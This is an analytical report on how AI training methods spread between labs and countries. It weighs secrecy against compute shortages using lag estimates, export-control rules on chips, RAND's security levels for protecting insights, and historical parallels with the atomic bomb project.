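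The developer effects are hard to interpret as secret methods because they also include the effects of better data, more skilled engineers and learning from a larger "teacher" model. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a main developer to score 15 per cent, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The study's compute figure appears to leave out the training of the original, which makes Nvidia look extremely efficient. Nvidia also described the technique in a public paper, so any advantage it gave did not come from a secret method.

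The study provides little evidence about the labs that publish least, because it includes few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and the margins of error are very large. Judging by the standard error, OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to more than 500 times more efficient.

The results also depend on the test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use to answer. When they added ten of them back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. The data end in March 2025, so the study also misses most of the period in which labs built reasoning models.

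The results contain only weak evidence that shared progress slowed down. The estimate was 0.702 for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.692 for the last period. Taken literally, this means that all the shared progress came before the middle of 2024, as we might expect if labs publishing less had cut off the supply of new public ideas. But the standard errors are large enough that there could have been a substantial gain after that, and the estimate for the main developers alone did keep rising.

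### How much a secret could cost a follower

A six-month embargo, like a six-month non-compete clause, would leave a follower needing about 1.7 times the leader's compute if methods improve threefold a year, or 3.2 times at Ho's higher estimate of tenfold. These figures are close to the maximum effect of a six-month embargo, since they apply only if it covers every method and nothing gets out by another route. Either would be a real disadvantage, but smaller than the tenfold gap in compute that many followers already face.

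Indefinite secrecy, like OpenAI's over GPT-4, could set other labs back further. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, methods that are two years old need nine times as much compute as current ones. Whether a secret lasts that long depends on how many other labs can find it, and few can test an idea that works only in a very large training run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Albergotti in 2024 that without public money for computing, only a small group would hold "insights that are hard to publish". As training runs get more expensive, fewer labs may be able to rediscover such an idea.

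Secrecy can also prevent others from putting an idea to uses that its owner doesn't want to pursue. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler design for computer processors. IBM came up with it in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and developed it with government money, and processors of this kind now run almost every smartphone. OpenAI's use of Google's transformer is a similar case in AI.

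People outside the big labs say they have noticed the difference. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Neither named a project that had stalled, and both run companies that benefit from free research. Still, academics and small companies would probably suffer most, since they can't hire a frontier lab's staff or repeat its experiments.

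The leaders' main competitors have many more ways around a publication ban. They study rival products, hire rival staff, hear the gossip, and can afford to run their own tests. Buck Shlegeris's rough guess that inside access is worth about two and a half months of foresight fits this view. Mertens and colleagues instead take the large developer effects as a sign that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. That could be true, but their data can't distinguish methods that other developers don't know from methods they know but haven't used.

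Both views could be right, since secrecy might delay a university by a year and a rich competitor by only weeks.

### The part played by Chinese labs

A method becomes public as soon as one lab that has mastered it publishes, even if the others don't. By February 2025 seven developers had released reasoning models. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its method secret, the chance that all seven would do so was 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. In fact, DeepSeek and Moonshot published detailed papers on the same day.

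Chinese labs have filled much of the gap that American labs left. DeepSeek published the details of small experts, compressed attention and large-scale reinforcement learning in its reports, and Western companies have used them. Chinese research has also become more prominent. Stanford HAI found that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Its chart of training-data sizes labels three models from 2025, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Two are Chinese (Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max), and the third is the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.

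Publishing by Chinese labs is only a partial substitute for publishing by the leading labs. A follower has to work out a leader's method before publishing it, so anyone who depends on DeepSeek's papers has to wait for DeepSeek to do that. Chinese labs can't pass on ideas that they lack the compute to discover. They also leave some things undisclosed, particularly about training data, as the low transparency scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest.

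Some Chinese companies have also started to withhold more. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, although it disclosed the model's approximate size and the amount of training text. DeepSeek, by contrast, added details about costs and data to the *Nature* version of its R1 paper that month. It released its V4 model in April 2026 with open weights and a technical report.

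Chinese labs have good reasons to publish while they are behind, since openness attracts users and researchers and gives away little that the leaders don't know. Those reasons would weaken if Chinese labs took the lead or came to depend on selling access to their models, as Google's did after ChatGPT. If Chinese labs then published less, university groups and small companies would lose their best source of working recipes, and American labs would lose free research from competitors who have had to learn to do more with fewer chips.

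## How compute limits what followers can do with ideas they know

A lab that fully understands a rival's method still needs compute to test it, to train a model with it and to run that model for customers. Followers usually have much less compute than leading labs. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI had spent even more.

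### Too few experiments to make an idea work

Most of the compute that AI labs pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. This is also true of MiniMax and Zhipu, although they can borrow ideas from the leaders.

Suppose a leader has enough compute for 70 serious tests a year, a follower has enough for seven, and one new idea in 20 works. The leader has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one good idea in a year, compared with 30 per cent for the follower. Copying removes much of this disadvantage, because the follower can use all seven tests on ideas that have already worked elsewhere. But it still has only seven attempts to find settings that suit its own data and chips.

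Smaller tests take less compute, but they can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which failed on its small models, is one example. Reliable news of a rival's success is therefore especially valuable to a lab that lacks the compute for the larger test.

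### Too small a training run to profit from it

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why followers might never catch up even if they got every new method immediately. New methods let followers train models as good as the leaders' old ones (the access effect), but they also let the leaders train better models (the performance effect).

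Here is an example with invented numbers. A leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. Some ability, such as finding software flaws without help, appears in models trained with at least 200 units of effective compute. Both labs keep the same chips and get the same new methods, which triple their effective compute each year:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 |
| After 1 year | 300 | 30 |
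| After 2 years | 900 | 90 |
| After 3 years | 2,700 | 270 |

The leader's models gain the ability during the first year and the follower's during the third. By then the leader has moved on to abilities that need 2,700 units, and its advantage is still tenfold.

Training costs have fallen quickly in practice too. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5, thanks to better chips as well as better methods.

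Leaders lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so better methods can hardly improve the leader's program and others catch up. But in automated share trading, where the profit goes to the fastest program, even a tiny lead can remain valuable.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model is too favorable to followers because it assumes that every developer's spending stays constant and that everyone gets new methods at the same time. In reality, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods to themselves.

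The model also leaves out the possibility that a method multiplies a large lab's compute by more than a small lab's. Gundlach and colleagues project that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a developer using 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount in 2023. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold gain that better chips would have given them over ten years.

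No serious follower trains with so little compute, so a narrower comparison is more useful. On their projections, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows by 63 per cent for every 4.1-fold increase in training compute. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore get about 45 per cent of the leader's gain from switching to the transformer.

This doesn't necessarily mean a longer delay for a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's. Such a follower reaches each scale later than the leader did, and gets the larger gain then. But a follower whose compute stops growing, perhaps because of export controls, also loses much of what it would have gained from new algorithms.

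*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which capability depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 50, the leader has a T of 100 and the follower has a T of 10. The leader's capability is 50 × 100 = 5,000, and the follower's is 10 × 10 = 100. If researchers then double A to 100 and publish everything, the leader's capability doubles to 10,000, but the follower's stays at 100 because it can't use the better algorithms until it has more compute.

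Researchers disagree about how much of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Ho and colleagues tried letting better algorithms change the exponents in their scaling law, which would make gains grow with scale, and found that the effect was negligible. But compute grew over time in their historical data, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and time. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they trained the old and new designs side by side, though a small error in the slope they measured would greatly change their projection.

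The finding may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because labs were scaling up. A country short of chips might look for, and find, methods that work well in smaller runs.

### Too few chips to serve the result

Running a model takes roughly 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and training it takes roughly 6N. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it was pretrained on, running it has used as much compute as pretraining did. While chips are serving customers, they can't be used for experiments.

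Reasoning models make this problem worse. If an ordinary model answers a question in 500 tokens and a reasoning model of the same size writes 10,000, the same chips can answer only about a twentieth as many questions with the reasoning model. Adding reasoning to a strong base model cost DeepSeek about $300,000, but offering such a model to millions of people costs far more.

Moonshot seems to have had this problem in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that the company mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about training clusters. Chinese chips are scarce too. According to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026), Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home.

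Releasing a model's weights is a partial solution, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. But the developer earns less from those users, so it has less money for its next training run.

### Converting a compute deficit into months

If a follower knows everything the leader knows, its delay depends on how much less compute it has and how fast effective compute grows:

delay in years = log(compute deficit) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

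At RAND's rate of 15-fold growth a year, which combines a threefold gain from better algorithms with fivefold growth in compute, a tenfold deficit causes a delay of about ten months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses nearly the same figures, 2.8 for algorithms and 5 for compute. Better chips account for a factor of 1.4 in the compute figure, and higher spending for about 3.6.

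If the follower also learns each method six months late, its methods are √3 = 1.73 times less efficient than the leader's. This adds log 1.73 / log 15 = 0.20 years, or 2.4 months, to its lag. The added lag is much less than six months because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits, and better algorithms account for only about 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

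The threefold rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* derived a similar figure from the falling cost of running models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for an estimate of this kind. The table shows how the delay changes across that range, and what would happen if compute stopped growing for both labs:

| Yearly growth | Delay from a tenfold compute deficit (months) | Extra delay from methods six months old (months) | Total (months) |
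|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3, compute 5 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| Algorithms 1.54, compute 5 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Algorithms 6.75, compute 5 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Algorithms 3, compute constant | 25.2 | 6.0 | 31.2 |

Throughout this range, as long as compute keeps growing, a shortage of compute sets followers back more than learning new methods late. A government would delay a follower more by limiting it to a tenth of the leader's chips than by withholding every new method for six months.

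The calculation assumes that both labs' compute grows at the same rate, that a method helps them equally, and that benchmark scores depend only on effective compute. It also assumes that the follower doesn't train on the leader's outputs. If the follower's compute grew only threefold a year instead of fivefold, its deficit would rise from 10-fold to 17-fold within a year, and its delay would grow by 2.3 months.

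The predicted delay of 12.6 months is much longer than most measured lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months for China from 2023 to 2025, and CAISI estimated about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a deficit of only 15^(7/12), or 4.9-fold. The deficit in the example was 10 × 1.73 = 17.3-fold, so Chinese labs appear to have about 3.6 times more effective compute than it predicts.

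Distillation could account for most of that difference, since Epoch AI thinks it might reduce the compute needed severalfold. Tuning models to public benchmarks could explain some of it too. Chinese researchers may also have found better methods of their own, or learned the leaders' methods in less than six months.

Assuming a tenfold deficit in spending may also be too pessimistic for the best Chinese models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. By the same formula, that ratio gives a delay of about eight months, close to the measured lags. The match is partly luck, since these shares include compute for every purpose. But RAND sensibly argues that China has enough compute for a few high-priority projects, so it can train individual models that compete with American ones,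 while the overall shortage limits how much else its companies can do.

### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a shortage of chips can lead to better methods. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. That helps explain why DeepSeek worked so hard to reduce communication overhead. Compressed attention and GRPO also saved memory and compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1.

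Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese companies and officials put more emphasis on efficient models and practical uses partly because they lack compute and capital. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, a scale that Chinese companies mostly can't match.

Labs with less compute may also have more reason to take risks. Epoch AI suggests that a lab with small training runs can try a risky design that might save a lot of compute, because it loses less if the run fails. A lab about to start a run many times larger may prefer a design it trusts. Meta's caution about mixture-of-experts and DeepSeek's early use of it fit this pattern.

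But rich labs have strong reasons to save compute too. A method that cuts a training bill by a tenth is worth ten times as much to a lab whose bill is ten times larger. Rich labs can also run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Even when a poor lab finds a better method, it may not catch up, because rivals can adopt the method too. If one lab has ten times the effective compute of another and both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. DeepSeek published its main compute-saving methods, and Western labs now use several of them. To narrow the gap, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader, or methods that it keeps secret.

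Epoch AI therefore doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold deficit by inventing or copying methods. It cites an economics paper that found a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other companies in related fields raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Companies therefore do benefit from others' research, but this benefit can't easily be converted into compute. Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the result.

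### The argument that small developers eventually catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that "meek models", which developers train on small budgets, will approach the performance of the best models even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. They start from a scaling law for a model's error, L, when it is trained with compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute lowers L below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of L above 1.7 by 30 per cent, so the gains keep getting smaller. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP lowers L by about 0.26, while going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers it by only 0.06.

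In the main example, a small developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while a leader starts with the same amount and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Under the formula, the gap in L peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but the gap is less than half its peak.

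The small developer still falls further behind in time. Its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. After ten years, its model is as good as one the leader could have trained nearly five years earlier, and that delay is still growing. The gap in error between followers and leaders can therefore shrink while the time lag grows.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap in scores between the best models overall and the best in a fixed price range had shrunk a good deal. But when they used parameter counts as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error does more than imitate a fixed body of text.

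In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues published a more general version, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). It shows that whether small developers catch up depends on how people measure capability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, small developers eventually catch up on it. If it has no maximum, they catch up only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

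One set of results can support both conclusions. Suppose a model has to complete a series of steps, with the same chance of error at each step. The table uses invented error rates, and gives the longest task that each model completes at least half the time:

| | Leader's success per step | Follower's success per step | Leader's longest task | Follower's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 99% | 98% | 69 steps | 34 steps |
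| Later | 99.9% | 99.6% | 693 steps | 173 steps |

The gap in success per step shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.3, while the gap in task length grows from 35 steps to 520. A user who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the difference between the two later models, but it would be obvious to someone who wants to leave the model alone for a week.

Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, matter once they pass a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can delay a country in reaching such a threshold but can't stop it permanently. When the outcome depends on which side is stronger, as it may between cyberattackers and defenders, a lead could remain valuable indefinitely.

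The conclusion about delay holds only if the restricted country's chips or algorithms keep improving exponentially. Even then, convergence can take a long time, and the gap may widen first. The argument is therefore a poor guide to the next few years, the period most export controls aim to influence.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But US law did not stop cloud companies from selling Chinese customers computing time on these chips, as Hess explains in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026).

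The US government has claimed that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If so, the strong results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model are poor evidence that a Chinese lab can do without restricted chips. Moonshot also planned a much larger successor, Kimi K4, and was looking for more Blackwell chips for it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

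After K3's release, US officials began to study how Chinese companies rent chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies from using cloud services to get around its export limits (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to The Business Times, it uses licensing to limit how much advanced American computing power Chinese companies can get from data centres in other countries.

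According to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times, Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Longer intervals would increase the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If each Moonshot model were five months behind on the day it came out, and the frontier then advanced steadily, the company would be eight months behind on average with six months between models, and 11 months behind with a year between them.

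The forecast depends on a complete loss of access, which may not happen. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Part of the public evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. China records imports by where the servers were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are first sent, so the gap suggests that many servers reach China through other countries. Not all of them contain AI chips, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is rare for ordinary servers.

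If Chinese labs' lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the rule contributed, because American AI companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two pressures together.

Even before the rule, Jie Tang of the Chinese company Zhipu warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they haven't released. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he also attributed the strength of those models to far greater compute and capital. Nobody outside the companies can check how good the models are, and Zhipu has an interest in getting more chips, but Tang's remarks go against a company's usual incentive to sound confident.

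Chinese-made chips could eventually weaken the controls. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware. By the end of June 2026, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a Chinese company can train a useful large model on domestic chips. It doesn't show that LongCat matched the best American models, because popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality.

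Gul considers it a strength that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, since the country doesn't depend on any one of them. But those companies have to share a limited supply of chips, which leaves each with fewer for experiments.

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was less certain about the longer term. It warned that labs with more compute can run more copies of their best models to help with research. If AI systems come to do most of that work, a shortage of chips will limit both how many ideas a follower can discover and how well it can use the ones it copies.

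## What it would take to keep an insight inside one lab or country

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips for years, and some people argue that it should guard the methods that run on those chips just as closely. Guarding them would take much more than publishing fewer papers, because a lab would also have to control what its own researchers tell each other.

### The case for secrecy

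Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the country's most important defence secrets were the methods that lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. American labs, he argued, protected these methods the way an ordinary start-up would. Thousands of people had access, staff talked about their work at parties, and a spy could look through the office windows.

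Aschenbrenner thought that well-kept secrets could be worth as much to the United States as 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, export controls raised compute costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. The size of the advantage depends on how long the secrets last. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms become about 3.2 times more efficient each year. At that rate, the United States would need two years of progress that no rival shares to gain a tenfold advantage, and four years to gain a hundredfold one.

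Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to think such secrecy is possible: only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour. He argues that even if security slowed research by 10 per cent, the country would be better off making 90 per cent as much progress and keeping it secret than having all its progress stolen.

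That comparison assumes that, without better security, China gets everything at once. In the cases traced earlier, followers took months even when labs had few precautions. A lab slowed by 10 per cent loses about five weeks of progress every year, while better security lengthens a rival's delay only once. If it added three months to the delay, and the rival's own research continued at the old pace, the slowdown would cancel the gain after two and a half years. Secrecy would look better against a rival that only copied, since that rival would slow down too.

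### Which predictions have come true

In his essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He correctly named reinforcement learning as a likely next step, and DeepSeek released R1 seven months later. But there is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method. DeepSeek had published its GRPO algorithm four months before the essay, and OpenAI itself announced the general approach.

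Aschenbrenner also expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The measured lags are well under a year, which could mean that the secrets leaked or that they were never enough to give such a long lead. The prediction is hard to test because it only applies if the secrets were kept.

Dean (2025) made more detailed predictions in *Security Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Dean expected China to stay about six months behind until early 2027, which fits most estimates for 2026 fairly well. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. There was no visible sign of this in late 2026, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still separate companies with competing models. Dean also predicted that American labs would change their office and staff security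 little through 2026, which outsiders can't easily check.

Dean did not expect the leading American lab to protect its secrets against the strongest attackers until 2028. That date may be too early, because the forecast relies on AI doing much of the security work, and AI progress has been slower than expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

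### How many people can share a secret

Dean's definition of security shows how little a thief needs to take. A lab is insecure if an attacker has more than a 5 per cent chance of getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's research. One kilobyte is about a paragraph of text, while a leading model's weights take up about 2 terabytes, two billion times as much. Dean mistakenly gives the ratio as a million.

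Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access to these secrets are passing them to a foreign government. This is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each person has the same independent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among n people is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
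|---|---|
| 1,000 (Dean's estimate for a leading lab) | 99% |
| 200 (Dean's forecast for 2027) | 63% |
| 30 (Aschenbrenner's "dozens") | 14% |

The 0.5 per cent rate is a guess, and Dean expects it to double in 2026. But if the true rate is anywhere near 0.5 per cent, a lab with a thousand insiders should assume it has a spy.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a lab could reduce the number of people who know each secret. With their 20 specialists, they listed 44 ways to lose an insight, in nine broad classes that include software attacks, stolen log-ins, spying through people, physical break-ins and compromised suppliers. They also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. Level 5 should plausibly stop most operations by 1,000 experts with up to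 $1 billion and several years.

The paper explains the levels using an invented company whose training team has a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, who works on another team, is deciding what training data to collect and needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on a laptop. |
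| 1 | Amateurs | Dr Chen logs in to a secure company system and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could. |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | Dr Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary of how the data affects the savings. |
| 3 | Crime groups and disloyal employees | A researcher on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company's system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these teams. |
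| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Two people must approve the summary, which carries a mark that identifies Dr Chen's copy. Each team's files have their own encryption keys. |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in a separate, shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and it crosses to Dr Chen's team on a storage device under a two-person rule. |

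From level 2 up, Dr Chen never sees the recipe, so someone who breaks into Dr Chen's account gets only the summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this separation of knowledge the "central organizing principle" of protecting insights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine what its staff know in the same way.

Separation also makes research harder. Dr Chen gets an answer but can't look through the recipe and notice that a different kind of data would suit it better. Visitors to the laser laboratories that Collins studied had the same problem.

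A lab can meet levels 1 and 2 with little trouble, and level 3 is similar to what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works. At level 5, people who handle the most sensitive insights could not work from home, would need approval for some travel and might have to live on site. They would also need a security clearance from one national government. The RAND report attributes the high cost to all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much comes from separation alone.

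Clearances could be a particular problem for American labs, which employ many researchers from abroad. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer who built missiles for China after the United States deported him over unproven claims of spying.

RAND's specialists agreed that separation was necessary but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Only one of them was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is weak evidence of how much these measures would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a lab should keep secret. None of their levels can stop a rival from discovering the same insight independently.

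### The case against secrecy

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several benefits of publishing. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so sharing it spreads the benefits at little cost. Labs waste less effort repeating each other's work. Letting researchers publish helps a lab recruit. The lab that had the idea can still profit from it because copying takes time.

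Bostrom nevertheless worried that in the long run openness would narrow the gaps between competing labs. If making a very advanced system safe takes six months of work after the rest is finished, a lab with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a lab with a three-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. Based on the lags measured so far, a six-month pause would use up most of the American lead over China. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but was much less sure about openness with code and scientific results.

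The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a different objection. Its essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether an extremely powerful system was safe, and that China would probably find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The essay proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. A lab could do this without publishing its methods, but rivals would still learn what is possible, which is often what they most need to know.

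### Two secrets of the atomic bomb

American officials and scientists had a similar argument after the war. Scientists who had worked on the bomb said its greatest secret was "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully", according to Time's *International Heads Up*. The bombing of Hiroshima had revealed that. The scientists expected other countries to need two to five years to build their own.

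Five days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the rules for what the report could include. A fact could go in only if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it once they knew the project had succeeded. It also had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. The government was therefore mostly releasing secrets it expected to lose soon.

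General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the technical details were what needed protecting. Critics replied that even a general outline would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the work of the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The Soviet Union used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers.

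Soviet spies also stole many of the details. They supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. Another historian, David Holloway, estimates that without spying it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. Gordin suggests that the spying may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so carefully, but it did spare them a lot of uncertainty.

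These estimates suggest that even very detailed instructions save a capable rival only a few years. The Soviet case doesn't isolate the value of knowing that a bomb was possible, because the spies had reported on the project before Hiroshima.

Keeping a single result secret can matter a great deal. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A few months later, a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly, and Germany chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this choice doomed the German bomb project. The labs that tried tree search after o1 made a similar mistake, with much smaller consequences.

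The comparison with AI is limited because building an atomic bomb took rare materials and enormous factories, while a lab that learns a new training method may already have the chips to use it. The two cases are more alike where chips are scarce. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviet Union manage with poorer ore. Similarly, a leaked method that saves compute would weaken chip controls.

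### What a lab could hold, and for how long

The table gives rough estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Kind of insight | How long one lab might keep it | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that users can see, such as step-by-step reasoning | Until release, then 2 to 5 months | The models that followed o1-preview |
| A result that any large lab would get from the same experiment, such as a scaling law | Months | OpenAI and Anthropic staff reportedly knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it |
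| A small training trick that leaves no trace in the product | A few months to two years | The waiting-time model, which depends on the number of capable rivals |
| A large training system and the experience of running it | One to three years | Mixture-of-experts, which took nearly three years to go from the Switch Transformer to Mixtral even though Google had published it |

The estimate for small tricks is the least certain, because nobody outside a lab hears about the ones that stay secret. Better security would also help most with these tricks. Security can't hide an ability that the lab is selling or stop rivals from running an obvious experiment, and it matters less for a large training system, which is hard to copy even with stolen code.

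A country can keep an insight only while every lab that has it keeps it secret. One lab at security level 4 achieves little if a domestic competitor has the same idea and works at level 2. A lab that is alone in paying for strict security also falls behind its domestic rivals, so the government would probably have to impose the same rules on every lab. Trade-secret law and publication embargoes would not be enough, since neither stops researchers from taking their general skills abroad.

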